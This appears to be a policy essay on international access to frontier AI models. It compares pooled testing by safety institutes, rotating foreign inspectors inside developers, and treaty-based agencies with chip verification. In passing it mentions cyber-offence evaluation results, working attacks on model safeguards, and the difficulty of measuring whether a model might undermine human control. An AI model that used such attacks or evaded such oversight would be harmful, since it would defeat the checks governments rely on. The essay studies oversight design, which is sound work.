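On their own, the American results suggest that o1 was better at hacking than existing models, whereas the British results suggest that it was level with them or slightly behind. The British set included 32 private challenges that no model could have seen in training. The two institutes also built their agents differently, so it's hard to say which result was nearer the truth, but having both was plainly better than having only one.

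In July 2026 the same two institutes assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, giving defenders a few days' notice of the model's capabilities before the weights were due to become public.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models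 and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, so the gap reflects the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get each one to do. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also based on a single benchmark. Still, a government without special access to the American models could have tested Kimi K3 but could not have made this comparison.

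Joint testing may also make it harder for one government to hold back a result. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The delay would have been more awkward if a partner in London had been waiting, though CAISI could still have withheld its own half of the findings.

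Britain and Canada are trying to build something similar. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the partnership does not guarantee Canada access to any model that AISI tests.

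### A contract for pooled access

A pool that tested unreleased models would need a contract much more specific than Britain's memoranda with developers. The developer could sign a single contract with all the members. That would give every member the same rights, but negotiations would take as long as the slowest ministry needed, and a dispute with one government could delay the rest. Alternatively, Britain alone could sign and share its findings. That would be quicker, but the other members would get reports but no access to the models.

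Separate contracts with a common annex look more practical. Each government would sign its own agreement with the developer, and the annex would set the model version, the level of access, the testing dates and the rules for exchanging results. Britain and the United States could attach the annex to agreements they already have. Other governments could join later, or leave, without reopening everyone else's terms.

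The annex should guarantee at least AL1 and 20 business days, which the pool might divide roughly as follows. One institute would spend the first three days making sure that the model worked with the testing tools, since such faults took up testing time with o1. Each institute would then spend ten days testing the model in its own field. A different institute would take the next four days to repeat the most worrying results. The institutes would use the last three days to compare findings and brief the developer.

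A developer will want one institute as its day-to-day contact, not ten. The simplest answer is to have a lead institute, but in the Network's exercises the leads have had a great deal of control. Adan and colleagues used the exercise reports to record every member's role, and found that the leads ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave things out, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen these roles.

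They propose that every participant should lead at least one category of tests, have direct access to the model, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools it helped build. A pool could meet most of these conditions by appointing a different lead for each field. AISI might lead on hacking and Singapore on languages, while one of the leads also handled routine contact with the developer. Developers would naturally choose CAISI for that job, but then every foreign tester's access would depend on the government best placed to cut it off.

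The rules on sharing would have to distinguish between a finding and the means of reproducing it. If AISI found a way around a model's safeguards, the working method could stay with AISI and the developer until the developer fixed the flaw. The other members would learn at once that the flaw existed, what it allowed and how much skill it took to exploit. A fixed date for releasing each report to all members, unless one of them objected in writing, would prevent a repeat of the DeepSeek delay.

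The EU AI Office would be a special difficulty because it can fine the companies whose models the pool would test. Developers would want a clause barring the use of pooled findings in enforcement. The Office might not be able to accept one, because it can hardly ignore evidence that a company is breaking the law. It might have to take part only in the less sensitive tests, or receive only the final report.

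Security clearances would divide the members further. The Network's exercises relied largely on public benchmarks, but serious tests on biological weapons would involve secret material. Four members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to Five Eyes and already have channels for such material. The others would need new arrangements or have to accept a summary from the four. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the think tank IAPS, lists a tiered structure among the Network's design questions. Tiers would make the secret tests possible, but Kenya and Singapore might reasonably ask whether the lower tier was worth joining.

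Finally, the members need a way to settle disagreements. When two institutes get different scores, they can exchange logs and run the test again, as the pilot teams did. They may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, as with the Eliot poem, and more computing won't settle that. It would be better to print both judgements than to average them. The developer should have a few days to correct factual errors, but no power to remove a finding.

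### Where pooling could go wrong

Singapore and Britain led all three of the Network's exercises and ran models in each. No other member ran models in more than two. Little stops a government from leaving the work to these two and reading the report. Such free riding does little direct harm, since an extra reader costs the testers almost nothing, and helping countries that can't pay is part of the purpose of pooled testing. It would become a problem if British or Singaporean taxpayers tired of funding the work. Charging membership fees scaled to the size of each economy would help, as would counting translation and expert review as payment. Some of these contributions are hard to buy elsewhere, as the Japanese and Telugu results showed.

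Speed is a more serious problem. The Network needed 20 months from its first meeting to publish guidance on the simplest kind of test. At the rates AISI has measured, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete grew roughly six- to sixteenfold in that time. But ten governments don't have to agree on general principles before they test a particular model. The pilot took about two months, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model. A pool could work nearly that fast if the lead for each field made the technical decisions and the other members could comment but not block. Small members would then have less say, which would take away part of what attracted them.

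Uneven skill matters in a pool because a weak test can mislead everyone who relies on it. An institute that fails to draw out a model's full abilities may report that a dangerous one is absent, and nine other governments may believe it. The repeat tests in the third week are meant to catch such errors. They would give the strongest institutes more work at first, though the weaker ones would learn from it. The pilot is a mildly encouraging precedent because Singapore found the fault in its mathematics test by comparing logs with two other teams.

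The pool would have no legal power to demand a model. Several governments together can still bargain better than one, because a developer that could easily refuse Kenya would hesitate to refuse a group that includes Japan, Britain and the EU. The EU could also fall back on its own right of access under the AI Act. But the United States would belong to the pool as well, and it could stop an exercise on an unreleased American model without leaving the Network. The other members ran the third exercise without the United States, which was possible because the models in the hacking strand were free to download.

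The objection that should most influence the design is that pooled testing can remove second opinions. If every institute relies on one test, a mistake in it affects all their results. Developers would also learn what the shared test contains and could, perhaps unintentionally, train their models to do well on it. If the American and British institutes had agreed in 2024 to use only the 40 public challenges, they would have reported that o1 was clearly ahead, and nobody would have seen the British results that pointed the other way.

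For this reason, the members should share access and findings more readily than they share tests. In fields where an error would be most dangerous, such as hacking and biology, two institutes could each build a test in private and compare results only after both had finished. This gives up some of the savings, but ten governments would still pay for two biology tests instead of ten.

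## The case for rotating international inspectors

Under bilateral agreements and pooled testing, testers mostly connect to the developer's servers from their own offices. Rotating inspectors would go to the developer instead.

When testers work on a company's premises, their questions, the model's answers and the logs stay there along with the weights. This matters because attackers target testers' own systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. A company that lets six governments test remotely depends on the security of six such systems. Companies would probably also be more willing to grant white-box access in a room they control.

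Inspectors working inside a company can learn things they couldn't learn through an API. For eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A government that wants to know how long it has to repair its power grid may find that estimate more useful than another test score.

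The case for using inspectors from several countries is strongest when the evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, and a Canadian minister may see no reason to do so. If a Canadian had been on the team, the minister could ask that person whether the hidden evidence supported the published conclusion. Five other governments could ask their own inspectors, so no single country would control what the rest heard.

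Rotation guards against capture, the tendency of inspectors to adopt the outlook of the people they inspect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several developers, acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies influenced the pilot's design, including an option for a company to leave silently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, reassigns them after at most seven years to keep them objective. Rotation also limits how much any one inspector learns about a company's plans, although more people learn something about them.

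### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for rotating international inspectors at AI companies, but several proposals contain parts of one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an international agency that would eventually try out inspections of data centres. A domestic scheme would come first, and its inspectors would mostly examine hardware, checking that nobody had tampered with the chips and that a centre's activity matched its reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list staff interviews among six ways of checking that states keep an agreement. Interviews need far less preparation than monitoring devices attached to chips, but their value depends on how well inspectors can tell when someone is lying.

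The closest working model for rotating international inspectors is domestic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", an outside team with ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI. These evaluators are independent organisations such as METR, and the plan would not give foreign governments access.

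Other American developers have made a weaker promise. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic announced the first placement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether a finding depended on it. International inspectors should insist on the same right to disclose redactions.

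In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to decline the audit. Inspectors sent by Japan or Kenya would have fewer such ties, and their careers would depend on their own governments. But a developer could end their access just as easily, unless a law or treaty protected it.

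### What arms inspectors have worked out

Over decades, arms control agreements have developed rules for who may inspect and what they may see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the treaty body that checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, proposes each inspector to the state by name. Under its standard agreement, the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If the state refuses, or later withdraws its acceptance, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its governing board. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many states have added, treats three months of silence as consent and requires the state to issue visas within a month of a request.

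The Chemical Weapons Convention usefully limits a state's power to reject inspectors. A state can reject names on the general list, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

The convention also contains the best-known rules on managed access. One member can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another at very short notice. The inspected state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspicion.

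No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, although its inspectors carried out thousands of routine ones. A government that requests one is accusing another of cheating, and it risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing and a retaliatory request later. A right to inspect an AI company on suspicion would probably go unused for the same reasons. Scheduled visits are much easier to ask for because they happen whether or not anyone suspects cheating.

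The nearest precedent for inspectors who belong to interested governments is ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Argentina and Brazil were once nuclear rivals, and both had enriched uranium in secret. Their presidents began visiting each other's plants in 1987, and the two countries created ABACC in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Most of them work for their national nuclear bodies, and ABACC borrows them for each mission, so its permanent staff can be small.

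A host country can admit inspectors and still keep some secrets. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and in 2004, after months of argument, the IAEA accepted a procedure that didn't require a full view of the machines. Inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and coming out. An AI developer might similarly let inspectors test a model thoroughly without showing them its training methods.

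The comparison fails because the proposed inspections would not be reciprocal. Brazil accepts Argentine inspectors partly because it sends its own to Argentina, but Canada and Kenya have no frontier laboratory to open to Americans in exchange. A true AI equivalent of ABACC would put American inspectors in Chinese laboratories and Chinese inspectors in American ones, which is much harder to imagine than anything proposed here.

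### Six inspectors, two weeks

The Californian developer in the earlier example plans to release a model in eight weeks. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore will each send one inspector for two of those weeks.

Selection has to start months earlier. Each government nominates three people, and a small secretariat, which the Network could provide, picks one from each list. The secretariat needs to choose people with a mix of skills. The Canadian inspector might bring the tests on power stations, the Kenyan might bring the fraud tasks, and the Japanese might have experience with model internals. Anthropic already says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and the same should apply to inspectors. It would also be sensible to require that inspectors haven't worked for any developer in the past two years, though this might rule out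 some of AISI's best people.

The US government sees all 18 names and has 30 days to object. It can't reject anyone after the visit is scheduled, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it rejects all three of a country's candidates, the seat stays empty and the final report records this. The seat isn't filled from another country because that would let the host choose its own inspectors by rejecting the others.

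The United States rarely gives security clearances to foreigners, so inspections should avoid American state secrets and leave questions about warheads to CAISI. Each inspector passes a background check in their home country and signs the developer's confidentiality agreement. Inspectors also need practice at keeping information confidential. METR (2026) describes giving new staff live mock questioning and using animal codenames for unreleased models. It also warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a listener can work out by elimination what it does have access to.

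A two-week visit has only half the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues assume, so the inspectors send their testing software ahead for the developer to check and install. The test questions stay encrypted until the inspectors arrive so that the company can't prepare the model for them. The inspectors spend the first two days setting up and the next five running tests, each in their own field. On the eighth day they interview staff and read incident logs. On the ninth, two of them repeat the tests that gave the most worrying results, and on the tenth the team drafts its report.

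| Material | What inspectors may do in the building | What they may take out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Question it with and without safeguards, fine-tune it, examine its activations | A fingerprint of the weights |
| Test transcripts | Read all of them | Scores, settings and number of attempts |
| Incident logs | Read a random sample, plus any that staff mention | A summary without names or code |
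| Training methods and compute figures | Two inspectors may read them to answer a specific question | Whether the figures support the company's claim |
| Working attacks on safeguards | Develop and repeat them | The existence and seriousness of the flaw |

The fingerprint is a short code that a standard formula computes from the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the model from it, but if the released model has a different code, it isn't the one the inspectors tested.

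Random sampling is a good way to limit what inspectors see. If 50 of 1,000 logs record a serious incident, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than nine times in ten. But this works only if the developer has listed all its logs. Baker and colleagues treat declared and undeclared activity as separate problems, and the second is harder. Inspectors will learn of a log missing from the list only if somebody mentions it, which is one reason to spend a day on interviews.

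The developer gets three days to propose redactions, on the same terms METR has. It can remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and the report must state where a redaction weakens the evidence for a finding. Any inspector who disagrees with the majority can add a signed page, subject to the same rules. The governments all receive the report and any dissents at the same time.

AI inspectors will often disagree, because they have nothing to measure as definite as the uranium that nuclear inspectors weigh. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Six inspectors could easily split on a question like that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,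 worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that somebody could verify. This is a good argument against asking inspectors to certify safety, but a weaker one against sending them, since governments still need to know what the evidence is. Heavy redaction, however, would leave governments with little except the inspectors' judgement.

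The team returns every two months, whether or not a launch is near. After each visit, two members leave and two new ones replace them, perhaps from Australia and South Korea. Once the scheme is running, each inspector serves for three visits over about half a year. All the inspectors' notes stay in the building, in a safe the company can't open.

### Finding and keeping inspectors

Half a year is a short time to understand a company, and a developer could wait for a difficult inspector to leave. The notes in the safe help, and so do staggered terms, because four of the six inspectors will always have been there before. But established inspectorates rotate much more slowly. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention generally limits its staff to seven years, and has made exceptions to keep experienced inspectors. A term of 18 months or two years would probably be better for AI,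 though it would weaken secrecy somewhat because each inspector would learn more.

The shorter terms would also require many people. Five developers with six visits a year would need 60 new inspectors annually, although without rotation about eight full-time staff could do the same 360 person-weeks of work. Few governments outside Britain and the United States have many experts to lend. EconoTimes cites a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

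Using the same team for several developers would solve most of the shortage, but OpenAI won't want an inspector who spent last month at Anthropic. Longer terms would ease the shortage without that problem. Governments could also borrow specialists from universities and other public bodies for a few weeks at a time, as ABACC does. Kenya, for example, might send a bank-fraud investigator with some training in AI, who might notice things that a machine-learning researcher would miss.

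A six-person team visiting for two weeks has 12 person-weeks, less than half of what METR spent at Anthropic on one main question. It can therefore check particular claims and run tests its members have already built, but it can't conduct a broad investigation on each visit.

### What the host controls

Inspectors depend on the host more than remote testers do because they need a visa as well as an invitation, while a tester in London can log in without a visa. American export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so some inspectors might need a licence before reading about training methods. The US government could stop a visit by processing the paperwork slowly.

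Fixed deadlines, like those in the Additional Protocol, would make slow paperwork a visible breach. The host could issue visas and licences for an inspector's whole term at the start, so that it would have to revoke them to keep someone out. A determined government could still block inspectors, but it would have to do so openly.

The host will suspect the inspectors of spying, as some inspectors in Iraq did in the 1990s. Inspectors are government employees, and some of their governments will certainly ask them for more than the report contains. Inspectors of six nationalities working in one room can watch each other, which helps prevent carelessness but is less effective against a professional spy. It is safer to show each inspector only what their task requires, and to bar the two who read about training methods from jobs at rival developers for about a year afterwards. Giving the governments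 a decent report would also help, because a nearly empty one would give them more reason to press their inspectors for an unofficial version.

### Between visits

Developers update models continually, and two months between visits is long enough to train, test and release a new version. The fingerprint shows that the weights have changed but not whether the change matters, since even a trivial adjustment produces a new fingerprint.

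The IAEA leaves seals and cameras behind to cover the time between inspections. AI inspectors could leave a locked computer that ran a fixed set of tests on each new version of a model and alerted the secretariat if a score rose sharply. This would catch a jump in hacking ability if the developer connected every version and hadn't trained the model on the tests, but it would miss behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

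A permanent desk at each developer would be better than visits every two months. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access with no end date (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Governments could combine permanent access with rotation by keeping two inspectors at each developer all year, on staggered terms, and adding a larger team before a major release. For five developers, the desks alone would take 520 person-weeks a year, against 360 for the visits, and a group of governments could staff that. The inspectors would also be present when an incident happened, instead of reading about it in a log weeks later.

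## The case for a treaty-based agency

A treaty would commit the US government to keep allowing foreign access. Without that commitment, even a Canadian inspector with a permanent desk at a Californian developer could lose it overnight. When the White House objected in September 2026 to British testers seeing new models before an American review, it broke no commitment to Britain. Under a treaty that guaranteed access, the same objection would have breached international law, and Britain could have challenged it in front of the other members.

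The United States has bound its own companies to a treaty before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed a law and the Commerce Department wrote regulations that made private American firms comply.

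A treaty can also reach developers in rival countries. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had released it, while American companies show both governments some of their models before release. These companies might accept foreign testers more readily if their Chinese competitors had to accept them too. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most of the field, since the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

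Treaty members can also agree in advance on penalties for refusing access, from a public finding of breach to sanctions. Today, a developer that refuses AISI access faces no penalty.

### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals for a treaty-based AI agency borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states as belonging to it. The IAEA writes safety and security standards, inspects nuclear sites, and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A Lawfare article on what could carry over to AI also lists its emergency response system. A board of 35 governments oversees the staff and decides most matters by majority vote. If a state breaks its obligations, the board can report it to the UN Security Council.

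Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Treaty members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that lack IAEA safeguards, so a country that refuses inspectors will struggle to fuel a reactor.

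The NPT doesn't require inspections of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States, which accepts some voluntarily. An AI agency would have to require inspections of the countries with the most advanced models, because those are the ones other governments want to inspect. Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive asked for such a body at the New Delhi summit. Taken literally, his proposal would require more of the US government than the NPT does.

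### Belfield's agency, phase by phase

Belfield's International AI Agency would grow out of the existing safety institutes. Like the IAEA, it would have two tasks, in this case spreading the benefits of frontier AI and making sure that developers build it safely.

In the first phase, the institutes test a generation of frontier models and produce evidence about the dangers. Belfield uses this phase to answer critics who say that governments agreed about nuclear risk in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Test results would give governments a firmer basis for discussion than predictions.

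In the second phase, the Network's members set up secure ways to exchange information, such as the date a company will start training a model or a set of dangerous answers from an earlier model. They also specialise, with one institute working on biology and another on methods for reading a model's internals. A test method becomes an international standard once the institutes agree it is the best one and each government writes it into its own rules.

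Governments then use the AI summits to turn technical agreement into safeguards. They might agree that a company must protect its model weights better as its models become more dangerous. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for such protection. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield would also give the summits a permanent secretariat to follow up on promises after each summit.

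The agency begins monitoring in the fourth phase, starting with an easy check of whether companies have published what they said they would. It then compares the companies' claims with the institutes' findings. Later it could check chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that show whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors enter data centres only in the fifth phase, on a trial basis, to check randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering. Belfield treats regular inspections as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA did not have a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

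By late 2026 governments had done much of the first phase and some of the second. The Network's members have tested models together and published guidance, but none has promised the others access to a model, which is the step that matters most. Belfield expects each phase to create pressure for the next, partly because companies will tire of answering the same questions from a dozen governments. So far that pressure has produced common methods, which require very little of a host state, but no obligations.

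Proposals also differ on what the agency would monitor. Belfield's agency would examine particular companies and data centres. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead, much as the UN's aviation agency does. Under that scheme Canada, for example, would learn that the United States had adequate rules for testing AI, but not whether a particular model could attack a power station.

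Belfield would like China to join the agency, to stop countries undercutting one another on safety, but thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. The obstacles to Chinese membership are general hostility, China's objections to American export controls on chips, and fear of Chinese spying. An agency without China would lack one of a treaty's main attractions, because it would inspect American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

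### Chips in exchange for compliance

Belfield proposes a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, to give countries a reason to join the agency. Parties to the agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant, as with nuclear exports under the NPT.

A treaty-based agency could work because very few companies make AI chips and the machines that produce them, and those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The rules wouldn't affect ordinary electronics, since the chips they cover are less than 1% of high-end chips.

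Governments would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording every sale. Reports from six large companies would be enough for a basic register. Random audits would follow, then security features inside the chips, and finally the link between sales and compliance. But smuggling is already a problem. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

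Gomes considers the bargain from the perspective of poorer countries, most of which can't train frontier models. Gomes argues that if rich countries only restrict access, users will move to unsupervised models and illicit suppliers. The proposal is for an institution like the IAEA that would keep downloadable models available while checks built into the hardware limit misuse. This would give Kenya a reason to join beyond access to others' test reports.

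The chip bargain puts pressure on the wrong countries. Saudi Arabia might well accept inspections to keep buying chips, but the United States is harder to pressure because American companies design them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the United States, which depends on their factories and machines. But Belfield says that the chip-producing states take part in today's export controls partly because they are allied with Washington. It's hard to imagine Taiwan withholding chips because an American company had turned away a Kenyan tester. The United States would need another reason to sign, and the most plausible one is the chance to see inside Chinese laboratories.

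### A draft that would halt frontier training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, is meant to prevent that.

The draft bans developers from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would cover new models of the kind that foreign governments now want to test. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in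 a declared and monitored building.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing power alone would not stop AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to use data and algorithms to do more with less of it. They therefore propose restricting some research as well, and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

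The draft has the clearest penalties of any of these designs. The agency's staff can refuse permission for a training run if the developer won't let them see enough of its data. A state that secretly works towards superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or an attack on its data centres. A government that would sign a treaty on testing might never sign one with that clause.

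The draft is strict, but it gives most governments very little access. The agency could test models trained within the limits, but other members would normally get at most a summary of the results. The agency's head could share details if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Members could not use a model they hadn't trained unless its owner agreed. Canada would therefore usually see less than AISI sees now under a non-binding memorandum. Inspections of suspicious sites would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory.

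Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and sketch a gradual approach to it. In an early stage, the two powers would tell each other about planned training runs above an agreed size. Each year they would also confidentially share information about their most important systems, but not the weights. If the two powers also sent the training notices to other countries, a foreign government would at least know when to ask for a test.

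### What an agency could check, and when

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How soon they could do so depends on the verification method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long dozens of methods would take to develop, assuming a well-funded state is trying to cheat.

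| Method | What it would show | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | The chips are where the owner says | High | Under 1 year |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | The chips can't join a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use and other readings with an approved baseline | The chips are still doing approved work | High | Under 2 years |
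| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | The developer trained the model as it said | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Adding a tamper-proof processor that watches the chip | What the chip is doing, with the option to block it | Medium | 2–5 years |

The second method in the table relies on a difference between training a model and using it. Thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a smaller group can answer customers' questions while exchanging little data with the rest. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. This requires no new chips, and inspectors would not need to see the company's code. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and better ways of training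 across scattered sites could make it ineffective.

To let verifiers check a declared training run, the developer would supply a detailed record, including copies of the model from different stages. Verifiers would repeat a few short stretches of the run in a data centre that both sides trusted and see whether they got the same result. This data centre would be hard to build, since each side would suspect the other of tampering with the machines.

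Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating without the others. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these last three almost immediately, though nobody knows how many violations they would catch. Until researchers make substantial progress on the hardware, a determined state could probably get round it. All six are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not detect smaller ones.

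The development times in the table count from the start of serious work, which has been slow to begin. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the chip security measures that other researchers had said in 2024 would take two to five years to develop. If a large effort began in 2027, tamper-proof processors might be ready between 2029 and 2032. AI might speed up the engineering, but Scher and Thiergart warn that methods designed to stop today's cheats are unlikely to withstand a superintelligent system.

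Governments can often give inspectors access instead of relying on new verification technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a special processor to find out what a chip is doing. A treaty that relied on inspectors could therefore start years before one that relied on new chips, provided governments and companies would tolerate the intrusion. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the nuclear agency's tools to see which might transfer to AI.

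### Testing models without policing limits

Checking that a state obeys a limit and finding out what a model can do are separate jobs. A developer might stay below a cap on computing and still produce a model that can attack a power station, or exceed the cap and produce one that is no use to an attacker. An agency that only counted chips and operations could assure Canada that nobody had broken the treaty, even if a model that complied with it could attack Canada's grid.

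Scher and Thiergart write that for a test to be trustworthy, the testers must have the right model, each side must be protected from theft by the other, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with the first two. They expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand a hostile state. Better hardware won't help with the third requirement, and they describe the science of evaluation as still at an early stage.

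For governments that want access, the power to test models is more useful than the power to police limits, and it is much easier to set up. A treaty on testing alone could require developers to announce a frontier model eight weeks before release and give the agency at least AL1 access for 20 business days. If the results suggested a hidden danger, the agency could ask for AL3 access. The agency wouldn't need to count chips. It would miss secret models, but that gap matters less to a government preparing for the next public release than it would in an arms control treaty.

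Nuclear arms control is a precedent for doing the jobs separately. States created the IAEA, the NPT and the later limits on American and Soviet missiles through separate agreements over more than thirty years. None of the designs above is such a testing treaty, but they don't rule one out as a first step.

### Members, votes, findings and money

A testing treaty wouldn't need every country; the United States and a dozen interested governments would be enough to start. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore (NUS), proposes an agency that would give the Network a permanent home without starting from a universal treaty. China's membership would make the treaty more valuable to American companies, but the agency would then have to keep the United States and China from spying on each other's models.

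The voting rules would determine whether governments could use their right of access. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must agree on every important decision, and either can veto what the technical staff propose. Two rivals might refuse to join on any other terms, but the rule would be bad for access because the host could block its own inspection. An access agency could avoid this by having its staff test each model once the developer announced it, without asking the board. The board would vote only on disputes and changes to the rules.

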